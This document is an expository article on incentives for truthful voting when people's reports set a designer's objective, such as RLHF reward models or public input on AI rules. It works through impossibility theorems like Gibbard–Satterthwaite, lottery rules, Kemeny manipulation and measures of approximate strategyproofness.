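# Approximate incentives for truthful voting when votes set a designer's objective

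## Votes that set an objective and why voters may misreport

Social choice theory studies rules that turn the preferences of many people into one collective decision. Its best-known results concern elections, where counting the ballots settles who wins. In less direct votes, people report what they want, a designer turns the reports into an objective, and a person, institution or machine then pursues it. The objective may be a ranking of possible outcomes, a set of weights on different goals, or a reward model, which is a trained function that gives a numerical score to anything an AI system might do.

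A voter who foresees how the designer will use the reports may get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call this strategic voting in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A theorem from the 1970s shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards it. A designer can still look for rules under which lying gains a voter little, and examine the disadvantages of those rules.

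Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that builds rules around people's self-interest. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people sharing a cake. If the person who cuts must choose second, self-interest leads them to cut it evenly. Voting rarely allows such a simple solution.

### From reports to outcomes

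Voters report their preferences, a rule combines the reports into an objective, and a person or system takes the feasible action that scores best on it. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) write the last step as an optimisation that chooses the available action whose predicted effects, weighted by their probability, best fit the preferences collected. They intend the formula to cover governments and firms as well as AI systems.

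One existing scheme collects public input on the rules for an AI model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a reasoning model told to apply the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and an automated procedure drafted changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest.

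OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec, so there is a loose link from ranking to behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), public feedback is one of several inputs, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The link was tighter in the research project *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which gathered public preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a written "constitution", and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January for its Claude models, also has a crucial role in training, but its listed authors are company staff, several Claude models and other contributors.

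*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the OpenAI survey, shows how much the details of a count can matter. It uses criteria that the same participants rated from −10 to 10, according to how much they wanted an answer to avoid or meet each one. In the fuller version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 therefore gets as much weight (10 × 1) as a shared criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average (5 × 2). The participants had little reason to exaggerate, because *CoVal* presents the score as a diagnostic of existing models, but they would have a reason if the same formula were used to set a training target.

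Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's reports into an objective without a committee in between. In the basic version, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people see two outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer, developers fit a reward model to the answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters are in effect voters. When developers pool comparisons from people who disagree, the fitting procedure resolves the disagreement, even though no one has chosen a rule for doing so. In late 2025, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues still described RLHF as widely used in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It is now probably best seen as one part of training, since OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that different aspects of behaviour, from following instructions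 to safety limits, often need different techniques.

The most ambitious proposal, from Konya and colleagues, is a signal of collective will that any institution could use. They want to record how people regard a wide range of possible features of the future and make the result free for governments, companies and AI developers. They leave open how to aggregate people's views. In late 2026 this idea is still at the campaign stage. Citizens' Track on AI is working to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In September, Landemore (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and national governments, should set the speed of development. In October, Austin (2026) argued in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials still make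 the decisions in private.

For now, the schemes that consult the public most openly are those in which a single report has the least predictable effect. This unpredictability keeps the temptation to misreport low, but it also makes the consultation less valuable. Konya and colleagues want participants to understand how each click changes what happens, because only then does a click express a deliberate choice about the future. But a voter who understands this can also predict what a false click would achieve, which makes misreporting more tempting.

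### Terms, and a first manipulation

Suppose n voters face m options. An option is anything the process can choose, such as a candidate, a policy or a way for a system to behave. A profile is a list of preferences, one for each voter. A voting rule takes the reported profile and returns a single option or a lottery over options. A ranking rule takes the same profile and returns a collective ranking of all the options. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses the older names "social choice function" for a voting rule and "social welfare function" for a ranking rule.

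Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters and three options on which common ranking rules disagree completely:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the collective ranking is C, B, A. Instant runoff puts the option with the fewest first places at the bottom, removes it and counts again. It removes C first, then B, so the ranking is A, B, C. Ranked pairs starts from head-to-head majorities. Here they form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and ranks the options B, C, A. With the same ballots, a designer who pursued the top-ranked option would pursue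 C under the Borda count, A under instant runoff and B under ranked pairs.

Under the Borda count, the nine voters whose true order is B, C, A can gain by misreporting. If one of them falsely ranks C last, C falls to 24 points and ties with B. If two do, B wins outright, which is what all nine wanted. The example is somewhat relevant to AI training, because pooled comparisons amount to a kind of Borda count under idealised conditions. *Aggregation* gives the conditions for one popular training method, Direct Preference Optimization. Developers must draw the pairs evenly from the model's own outputs, and a standard statistical model of choice must describe the raters correctly. Both conditions often fail in practice.

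Rankings don't show how much a voter cares. A voter's utility for an option measures how good the option is by the voter's own standards, and their utility for a lottery is the average over its possible results. Welfare is the sum or average of all voters' true utilities, and it is the usual measure of what a scheme achieves. This assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which not everyone accepts. A manipulation is a false report that gives a voter higher true utility than the honest report would have. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can manipulate it, whatever the other voters report.

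### Two voters, two options

The smallest useful example has two voters and two features, such as how thorough and how brief a system's answers are. A voter's utility for an option is the sum of the option's feature values, each multiplied by that voter's weight for the feature. Voter 1 cares only about the first feature and has weights (1, 0), while voter 2 cares only about the second and has weights (0, 1). The feasible options are a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0).

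The designer adds the reported weights and picks the option that scores higher on the total. If both voters report honestly, the total is (1, 1). Option a then scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and option b scores 3/4, so a wins.

Suppose instead that voter 1 reports (1, −1), claiming to dislike a feature they are actually indifferent to. The total is now (1, 0), so a scores 1/2 and b wins with 3/4.

| | Voter 1's true utility | Voter 2's true utility | Welfare (sum) | Score if both are honest | Score if voter 1 lies |
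|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Option b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Voter 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, voter 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and welfare falls from 1 to 3/4. A range of lies produces this result. If voter 1 reports (1, −t), the total is (1, 1 − t) and option a scores 1 − t/2, so any t above 1/2 is enough.

A designer who trusted the reports would want to add up the weights, because the total picks the option with the highest welfare. The same property makes the method easy to exploit, because a voter can gain influence over the result by inventing a strong opinion about something that matters to someone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues build a similar case for RLHF, in which one rater ruins the result for everyone else by overstating the importance of a feature that no rater cares about.

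### What the voter is trying to change

We can model voter 1 as wanting the objective to resemble their own weights, or as wanting a good outcome and treating the objective as a means to it. The choice of model affects which rules look safe.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example of the first kind of motive. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10, while two others give it a 6. If all three report honestly, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, the first evaluator lowers the average to 4, which is closer to their true rating. If the designer uses the median, or middle rating, the result is 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues note that the median is strategyproof provided that the evaluator's only goal is to bring the collective rating closer to their true one.

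The proviso is demanding. Suppose three evaluators rate two responses, x and y, and the system will give whichever has the higher median. The first evaluator honestly rates x at 6 and y at 5. The other two give x a 3 and an 8, and both give y a 7. The medians are 6 for x and 7 for y, so y wins. If the first evaluator instead reports 10 for x, its median rises to 8 and x wins, which is the result this evaluator prefers. The median for x is now further from the evaluator's honest rating of 6, so an evaluator who cared only about the ratings would not tell this lie, but one who cares about which response the system gives has a reason to.

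The two-voter example also shows that moving the total closer to a voter's true weights is different from getting that voter a better outcome. If voter 1 reports (1, −1/4), the total moves closer to voter 1's true weights, but option a still wins and voter 1 gains nothing. If voter 1 reports (1, −3), the total becomes (1, −2), which is further from voter 1's true weights than the honest total, but option b wins.

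Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that raters try to influence the trained system's behaviour. They define a rater's utility as the average value, measured by that rater's own reward function, of what the system does across the situations it meets. They contrast this with earlier work by Hao and Duan, in which raters care about the estimated reward. Assuming that raters care about behaviour seems better for most purposes, since people live with what a system does and seldom see the reward function behind it. A published set of rules may be an exception, because some voters will care what the text says whether or not any system obeys it. A model can allow for this by counting the text as part of the outcome.

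### The whole chain as one voting rule

When voters care about outcomes, a procedure in which votes set an objective can be treated as a voting rule. Suppose the set of feasible options is fixed, and the designer always combines reports in the same way, picks the option that scores best under the resulting objective, and breaks ties by a settled method. Each profile of reports then leads to one option, or to one lottery over options, which is all that a voting rule requires. This is true whether the objective is a list of weights or a neural network with billions of parameters.

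The limits that fifty years of theorems place on strategyproof voting rules also apply to RLHF, even though raters do not vote on outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this by translating each training problem into an election whose voting rule always returns what the trained system would have done. If no rater could gain by misreporting in training, no voter could gain by misreporting in the election. A strategyproof training method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule, so it is subject to the same limits.

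The argument depends on several conditions, and a designer may be able to encourage truthful voting where some of them do not hold. Many classical theorems assume that voters may hold any preferences over the options. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum of a few features, only some patterns of preference can occur, and rules that fail to ensure truthful voting in general may succeed. The argument also requires a set of options that does not depend on what people report. When voters do not know which options the objective will govern, they face a family of voting rules, one for each possible set, and a lie that helps a voter under one rule may hurt them under another. Where a committee can overrule the result, as in OpenAI's process for the Model Spec, the chain from votes to outcome is a fixed rule only if the committee's behaviour is predictable.

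### What false reports cost, and how much incentive to tolerate

The most obvious loss from misreporting is welfare, which falls by a quarter in the two-voter example. The designer also loses information because, as Conitzer and colleagues observe, nobody can take votes at face value once people vote strategically. When votes set an objective, the harm continues after the choice that prompted the misreport. Suppose voter 1 reported (1, −3) to secure option b, and the designer later applies the same total, (1, −2), to a new pair of options with features (1, 1) and (1/2, 0). Honest weights would have picked (1, 1), giving each voter a utility of 1. The misreported total picks (1/2, 0), giving voter 1 a utility of 1/2 and voter 2 a utility of 0.

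Now suppose both voters are strategic, and the designer limits each reported weight to between −1 and 1 and breaks ties by tossing a coin. Voter 2's best reply to (1, −1) is (−1, 1), and neither voter can then do better by changing only their own report. Although the voters have clear and quite compatible preferences, their reports add up to (0, 0), so the objective favors no option and the coin decides. Expected welfare is 7/8, which is higher than when only voter 1 lied, so an honest voter among strategic ones suffers most. A designer who cares about treating voters equally may mind that more than the lost welfare.

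The main reason to accept some incentive to lie is that eliminating it severely limits the welfare a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues find that a strategyproof training method can guarantee no more than 1/n of the best achievable welfare. A rule that leaves voters a little to gain from lying may do far better, provided they mostly answer honestly anyway.

The argument depends on that proviso, because a lie that gains the liar little can still cost everyone else a lot. If option b in the example were (0.51, 0), voter 1 would gain only 0.01 by reporting (1, −1), but the lie would still change the result and reduce welfare from 1 to 0.51. If people lie whenever they gain by it, however little, a scheme with a tiny incentive to lie can turn out as badly as one with a large incentive.

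Voters may not take every chance to gain by misreporting. Voter 1 had to know the options, the counting method and voter 2's weights, and had to work out a report that would change the result. Many people would not bother for a hundredth of a point, and a guess could easily go wrong. Conitzer and colleagues accept that voters who know little about each other's preferences, or about the rule, may have less incentive to manipulate. But they add that a designer often cannot guarantee such ignorance, just as secrecy about how a computer system works often cannot guarantee its security.

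## What no voting rule can do

The simplest answer to misreporting would be a strategyproof voting rule, but by the early 1970s theorists suspected that no worthwhile rule had this property. Gibbard confirmed it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) for rules that make no use of chance, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any voting rule with these features:

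- Each voter submits a ranking of all the options without ties, and any such ranking may be a voter's true one.
- The rule picks a single option and makes no use of chance.
- At least three options can win, meaning that each of them wins at some profile.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship. One particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, and nobody else's ballot has any effect. Gibbard noted in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) that there must still be a dictator if voters may rank options as equal. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof without a dictator, because the only way to lie is to vote for the option one likes less.

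Many proofs assume unanimity, meaning that an option wins whenever every voter puts it first. Bandhu and Kumar (2025), in *A new induction proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, point out that for a strategyproof rule this is the same as assuming that every option can win. If A wins at some profile and the voters switch, one at a time, to rankings with A on top, A must keep winning after each switch. Otherwise the voter who just switched, and now likes A best, would gain by going back to the old ballot.

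### Two voters and three options

Suppose a rule for two voters and the options A, B and C is strategyproof and unanimous. ABC denotes the ranking that puts A first, B second and C third. The following argument is a variant of the one in Sen's *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (2001).

Let voter 1's ranking be ABC and voter 2's BAC. C cannot win, because voter 1 could then put B first, the two ballots would agree on B, and voter 1 prefers B to C. So either A or B wins. Suppose it is A. (If it is B, swap the two voters' names and the names of A and B, and the rest of the proof is the same.)

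While voter 1 reports ABC, no report by voter 2 can make B win, since a voter 2 whose true ranking is BAC would gain by making that report. If voter 2's true ranking is BCA, B still cannot win, and neither can C, because voter 1 would again do better by putting B first. So A wins, although voter 2 likes it least. If any other report led to B or C, voter 2 would make it, so A must win whatever voter 2 reports. A must also win if voter 1's true ranking is ACB, because otherwise voter 1 would gain by reporting ABC. Voter 1 can therefore make A win by putting it first.

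Voter 1 can also force the other options. Let voter 1's ranking be CAB and voter 2's BCA. B cannot win, because voter 1 prefers A and can force it. A cannot win, because voter 2 prefers C and could get it by putting C first, as voter 1 does. So C wins. C must also win if voter 1's ranking is CBA, or voter 1 would gain by reporting CAB. Now voter 1 has CBA, voter 2 has BCA, and C wins. This is the situation at the start of the proof with A and C swapped, so the same reasoning shows that voter 1 can force C. Swapping B and C throughout this paragraph shows that voter 1 can force B too, so voter 1 is a dictator.

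With only two options, a voter who can force one option can't necessarily force the other. For example, the rule "choose A unless both voters ask for B" is strategyproof and unanimous, but each voter alone can force only A.

### Adding more voters

The same steps work for two voters and any larger number of options. To extend the result to more voters, Sen assumes that it holds for n − 1 voters and derives it for n. The derivation starts with a strategyproof, unanimous rule for n voters and requires voters 1 and 2 to submit identical ballots. This gives a rule for n − 1 voters, with the pair counted as one voter.

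The pair cannot gain by lying. If both members have the same true ranking, they can switch to the same lie one at a time. Because the original rule is strategyproof, neither switch can improve the result by that ranking, so the two together can't either. The rule for n − 1 voters is therefore strategyproof and must have a dictator.

Suppose the dictator is some other voter, whose favourite is A. We need to check that A still wins when voters 1 and 2 hand in different ballots. If B won instead, voter 1 could make A win by copying voter 2's ballot. No voter can gain by lying, so voter 1 must prefer B to A. Now suppose voters 1 and 2 both truly had voter 1's ranking. A would win if they were honest, but voter 2 could make B win by handing in the same ballot as before. Since voter 2 can't gain from that lie, voter 1's ranking must put A above B, which is a contradiction.

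Now suppose the pair is the dictator. With everyone else's ballots fixed, voters 1 and 2 face a strategyproof, unanimous two-voter rule, so one of them dictates. The same one must dictate whatever the others report, because otherwise some voter j could transfer the dictatorship from voter 1 to voter 2 by changing their own ballot. Choose options A and B such that j truly prefers A to B, and let voter 1 put B first and voter 2 put A first. The outcome is B if j reports honestly and A if j changes the ballot, so j gains by lying. The original rule is therefore a dictatorship.

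Nipkow's *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem. It derives the theorem from Arrow's impossibility theorem, an older result about rules that produce a collective ranking.

### How often, how much and who would notice

The theorem guarantees at least one profile at which some voter could gain by lying, but such profiles may be rare. Suppose that eleven voters choose among three options, and voter 1's favourite wins unless all ten other voters put the same option first and voter 1 puts it second, in which case that option wins. This rule isn't a dictatorship, so it must be manipulable, and it is in two ways. When the other voters' shared favourite would win, voter 1 can make their own favourite win by falsely ranking the shared one last. When nine of the other ten voters put voter 1's second choice first, the tenth may gain by falsely doing the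 same. If all rankings are equally likely and independent, some voter can gain by lying at about one profile in 9,800.

The rule is almost a dictatorship, so few designers would want it. More balanced rules tend to offer more opportunities to lie, and *The Geometry of Manipulation* proves a minimum frequency for them that rises with a rule's distance from dictatorship. But the original theorem does not give their frequency for a particular rule and electorate.

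The theorem doesn't address how much a voter gains by lying. Its proof uses only the order of a voter's preferences, so a lie that gains a thousandth of a point counts as much as one that turns the voter's worst result into the best. The theorem also compares honest and false reports with everyone else's ballots held fixed, so it doesn't show whether a real voter would notice the opportunity.

A designer can try to get around the theorem by giving up one of its conditions:

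| Condition | Way to give it up | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more options can win | Offer two options and take a majority vote | Whoever selects the two options has great power |
| Voters may have any ranking | Ask questions on which preferences follow a pattern, such as closeness to an ideal point on a scale, where the median works | Real preferences may not fit the pattern |
| The rule makes no use of chance | Choose by lottery | Strategyproof lotteries have severe limits of their own |
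| Honesty must be best whatever the others report | Require only that honesty be best on average, given a voter's beliefs | The designer must know something about those beliefs |
| Any gain counts, however small | Tolerate gains of up to ε | A lie that gains the liar little may cost others a lot |
| Voters care only about which option wins | Charge voters for influence | Voters differ in what they can afford |

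Restricting voters' preferences avoids the impossibility result only if the restriction is of the right kind. Sen's proof requires only that, for any two options, a voter could rank either one first and the other second. With ten options, 90 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings can meet this condition. Bandhu and Kumar also adapt their proof to a differently structured set that needs only 20 rankings. A designer who expects preferences to depend on a few shared features can check whether any two options could still be a voter's top two, in either order. If so, the impossibility result still applies.

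### Scores, grades and cleverer ballots

A ballot can convey more than a ranking and still give voters a reason to lie. Suppose voters score each option from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. A voter honestly values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. If the other voters' totals are 20 for A, 25 for B and 10 for C, this voter should give B less than 5 so that A wins. If the totals are instead 10, 20 and 25, A cannot win and the voter should give B more than 5 to stop C, so no single score for B is best in both cases.

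Gibbard's 1973 theorem extends the problem to game forms, which are procedures in which each participant chooses from a set of possible actions and the actions together determine the result. The actions might be scores, grades, approvals, or complete plans for a debate with several rounds of voting. A dominant strategy is an action that serves a participant at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. Gibbard proved that if a game form without chance has three or more possible results and gives every participant a dominant strategy no matter what they prefer, one participant is a dictator.

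The revelation principle helps explain why. Suppose a procedure gave every voter a dominant strategy. The designer could get the same results by asking each voter for a ranking and having a computer play the dominant strategy for that ranking. No voter would gain by submitting a false ranking, because the computer would then play a strategy no better for that voter than the dominant one. The designer would therefore have an ordinary strategyproof voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to it.

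A strategyproof rule that involves no chance also can't use the information that scores add to a ranking. Suppose two voters have the same ranking, but one prefers A to B strongly and the other only slightly. If the strong voter's scores led to A and the slight voter's scores led to B, with all other ballots the same, the slight voter would submit the strong voter's scores instead. The rule therefore has to choose the same outcome for both. This seriously limits a designer who wants to maximise welfare, because welfare depends on how much people care.

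When a procedure makes honesty in voters' interest, a better ballot can still help them see that. According to *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, a strategy may be dominant without being obviously dominant, and replacing a procedure with a single round of simultaneous reports can make the strategy's advantage harder to see. A designer can therefore use the classic revelation principle to determine which results are achievable, but it is a poor guide to which format people will understand.

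### Letting chance decide

Many procedures break ties by lot. Gibbard argued that judging whether such a procedure is manipulable requires including the tie-break, and that the full procedure then turns ballots into a lottery over the options. In his 1977 paper, he studied all rules of this type in which voters rank the options without ties. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it prevents manipulation for every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking.

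He gave three examples of strategyproof rules, which he called unattractive. One is to draw a ballot from a hat and choose its top option. Honesty is best because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result. Another is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, using the rankings already collected. A lie can only move the result from the option the voter prefers to the other one. The third is to toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

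In the 23-voter profile where the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each pick a different winner, 8 voters rank A first, 9 rank B first and 6 rank C first. Drawing a ballot elects A with probability 8/23, B with probability 9/23 and C with probability 6/23. Drawing a pair elects each option with probability 1/3, because the majorities form a cycle and each option wins exactly one of the three contests.

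Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or has only two possible results. He proved this by considering the smallest possible lie, which is to swap two neighbouring options on a ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, this swap can only move probability from the option that moves down to the one that moves up.

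Suppose instead that swapping two of a voter's lower choices raised the total chance of the voter's top two options by 1%. A voter who valued the top two almost equally, and everything else at almost nothing, would gain from the swap. Gibbard then showed that the probability a swap moves is the sum of two amounts. One depends only on the ballot of the voter making the swap, and produces the rules that follow one voter. The other depends only on how the voters order the two swapped options, and produces the rules with two possible results.

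Drawing pairs is flawed because B can win even when everyone's ranking is ABC, if the draw is between B and C. A rule is Pareto efficient if it never chooses an option when there is another that every voter prefers. With three or more options, this excludes every rule with only two possible results, since everyone might prefer a third option to both. A strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule must therefore be a lottery over dictators. If it also treats all voters alike, each of the n voters has a 1/n chance of being the dictator. This rule is called random dictatorship, and it is the same as drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top option.

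Random dictatorship gives minorities a chance in proportion to their numbers, but it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose each of ten voters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that voter and 0 to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.9 to each. Each voter's expected utility under random dictatorship is 0.1, whereas the compromise would give each 0.9. Gibbard proved that if a strategyproof rule for three or more options never produces a lottery that every voter would exchange for another, the same voter must always decide the outcome.

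The loss in this example has the same form as the 1/n limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues found for strategyproof training. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer describes every rule in Gibbard's class as either indecisive or unfair.

Relaxing Gibbard's assumptions to allow other kinds of ballot doesn't help much. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result to any procedure with finitely many options, voters and actions. If voters always have a dominant strategy and use it, the procedure is again a lottery over rules that one voter controls and rules with two possible results.

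The other approach is to assume that voters don't know how the rest will vote. In *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) required honesty to be best only on average, for a voter who believes the other rankings are independent draws from one distribution, but they required this for every possible distribution. They found that, with three or more options, a rule that treats voters alike and nearly always respects unanimous first choices must still be close to random dictatorship. Uncertainty is therefore more useful to a designer who can say something specific about what voters believe.

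### When the result is a whole ranking

When the objective is a ranking of all the options, voters' preferences over the possible collective rankings follow from their preferences over the options. For example, a voter who likes A best and C least is unlikely to favour a ranking with C on top and A at the bottom. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply directly if voters could have any preferences over rankings, since each ranking could then count as an option. The restriction on their preferences might therefore leave room for a strategyproof rule.

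*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters want the collective ranking to be as close as possible to their own by Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. A voter whose ranking is ABC therefore prefers BAC, at distance 1, to CAB, at distance 2. If the designer later uses the collective ranking as an objective to choose between two options, and every pair is equally likely, the distance is proportional to the chance that the voter gets the less preferred one.

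The best-known ranking rule based on this distance is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots. Lederer gives an example with five voters and four options in which one voter can manipulate it:

| Ballot | Distance from DABC | Distance from CDAB |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: ABCD | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 2: CDAB | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 3: DBAC | 1 | 4 |
| Voter 4, honest: BCDA | 4 | 3 |
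| Voter 4, lying: CBDA | 5 | 2 |
| Voter 5: ADCB | 2 | 3 |
| **Total if voter 4 is honest** | **13** | **14** |
| **Total if voter 4 lies** | **14** | **13** |

If everyone is honest, the rule chooses DABC, which is at distance 4 from voter 4's true ranking. If voter 4 falsely puts C above B, the rule chooses CDAB, which is at distance 3.

Lederer's main theorem shows that other ranking rules have the same problem. It concerns rules that are anonymous, meaning that who cast which ballot makes no difference, and unanimous in the sense that if every voter ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too. No such rule is strategyproof if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or if there are four options and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

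With three options or fewer, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, given a suitable way of breaking ties. The impossibility theorem for rankings therefore doesn't cover three options, whereas the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for single winners already applies with three possible winners. The theorem for rankings is also weaker because it requires anonymity. Lederer cites earlier work that constructs unanimous, strategyproof ranking rules which treat voters unequally but have no dictator.

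Rules that meet all the conditions can exist when the number of voters is odd. A computer search showed that they exist for four options and three or five voters, but this is unlikely to be of much use to a designer. Lederer shows that with five or more options and any odd number of voters, three or more, no rule meets all the conditions if the collective ranking must also respect any preference shared by all voters but one. All common ranking rules meet this extra requirement once there are enough voters relative to the number of options.

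The proof relied on a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. With two voters and five options there are 14,400 profiles, and a ranking rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. Lederer encoded the required properties in a formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. The solver showed in under a minute that no assignment satisfies it, and did the same for four voters and four options.

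The other cases follow from these two. A strategyproof rule for more options would yield one for fewer, because the designer could add dummy options at the bottom of every ballot. A rule for more voters would also yield one for fewer, because the designer could copy each ballot several times. As in the argument about paired voters, changing a voter's copies to a lie one at a time would never help that voter, so changing all of them wouldn't either.

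A readable version of the proof for two voters and five options takes more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the entire theorem. Lederer also proves by hand a related result about ranking rules that adopt the majority's order whenever the head-to-head majorities form a consistent ranking. Any such rule is manipulable when there are at least four options and either an odd number of voters from nine upwards or an even number from 18 upwards.

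How worrying these results are depends partly on whether voters care equally about every pair. In the Kemeny example, voter 4's lie moves C above both D and A, as this voter wants, but also above B, the voter's favorite. If the designer later had to choose between B and C, the lie would backfire. Lederer notes that, as Bossert and Sprumont proved in 2014, a lie under the Kemeny rule can never put more pairs in the voter's preferred order without losing some that honesty would have put in that order. The net gain can still be large, and Lederer finds that many common ranking rules do badly on a worst-case measure of it.

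How the designer will use the ranking affects which pairs of options voters care about. If the designer will pursue only the top option, voters have reason to care only about that, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. If any two options might be the only feasible ones, counting all pairs equally is more reasonable, and Lederer's theorem applies. Between these extremes, voters might care about every position but more about the higher ones. It is still an open question whether any such weighting allows an attractive strategyproof ranking rule.

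## Choosing a measure of approximate truthfulness

Almost every rule worth considering can be manipulated at some profile, so knowing this doesn't help a designer choose between two of them. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) groups existing measures of manipulability by whether they concern the burden a manipulation places on the voter, the benefit it brings, or how often one is possible. It also proposes a new measure, the number of extra honest votes that a lie is worth. A designer can use this number, the most utility a lie can add, the largest factor by which it can multiply utility, or the share of profiles at which some lie works. These measures often rank the same rules differently.

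### The additive gain

Let P be a profile in which voter i reports honestly, and let P′ be the profile that results if this voter lies and nobody else changes their ballot. Rescale every voter's utilities so that the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0. The additive gain is

ε = the maximum of uᵢ(f(P′)) − uᵢ(f(P)).

Here, f(P) is the rule's outcome at profile P, uᵢ is voter i's true utility (or expected utility, if the rule involves chance), and the maximum is over all voters, profiles and lies. A rule with ε = 0 is strategyproof.

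Because the scale runs from 0 to 1, ε alone doesn't show how much money a voter could gain by lying. The maximum gain is ε times the difference in value between the voter's best and worst results. If ε = 0.001 and that difference is 10,000 dollars, the voter can gain at most 10 dollars. Honesty is then sure to be their best choice only if avoiding the time, effort or discomfort of lying is worth more than 10 dollars to them. A company for which the difference is 10 million dollars could gain up to 10,000 dollars under the same rule, enough to pay for some research into how others will vote.

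Repeated votes can also increase the total gain from lying. If a scheme holds a vote every day, and lying costs nothing once a voter has learned to do it well, the 10 dollars becomes 3,650 over a year. A designer who knows the stakes can calculate how small ε must be. If each lie costs at least 5 dollars and nobody has more than 50,000 dollars at stake, an ε just below 0.0001 is small enough.

A manipulable rule that doesn't use chance can't come close to such a figure unless the designer can assume something about voters' utilities. Suppose a lie changes the winner from X to Y, and the liar prefers Y. A voter with the liar's ranking could have a utility close to 1 for Y and everything above it, and close to 0 for X and everything below it, and the gain would then be close to 1. Plurality (where the option with the most first places wins), the Borda count and instant runoff therefore all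 have an ε of 1, the worst possible.

The result is less extreme if utility falls by the same amount with each step down a voter's ranking. Under plurality, a voter whose favourite has no chance may be able to change the winner from their last choice to their second choice, a gain of m − 2 steps out of m − 1. Under the Borda count, a voter can do the same by moving their second choice to the top of the ballot. A voter cannot change the winner from their last choice to their first under either rule, because an honest ballot already gives the favourite the largest possible advantage over the last choice. Both rules therefore have an ε of (m − 2)/(m − 1), which is 2/3 with four options and 8/9 with ten.

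Campbell and Kelly measured gains in steps like these in 2009. Berker and colleagues report their finding that a non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners can keep the largest gain small only by giving one person a great deal of power. Choosing the winner by lottery is a better way to get a small ε, because each ballot can then be limited to shifting the probabilities slightly.

### The incentive ratio

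The incentive ratio replaces the difference with a quotient:

γ = the maximum of uᵢ(f(P′)) / uᵢ(f(P)).

By convention 0/0 counts as 1, and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The measure comes from the study of markets. Lederer notes that in one standard market model where buyers have linear utilities, no buyer can more than double their utility by lying, and that the same limit of 2 holds for the Nash product rule, which divides a budget among projects based on which ones each voter approves.

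If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a ratio of γ implies an additive gain of at most 1 − 1/γ. A ratio of 2 therefore still allows a gain of 1/2, and a designer who wants ε = 0.001 needs a ratio of about 1.001. A small additive gain, however, does not bound the ratio. A lie that raises a voter's utility from 0 to 0.001 has an additive gain of only 0.001 but an infinite ratio.

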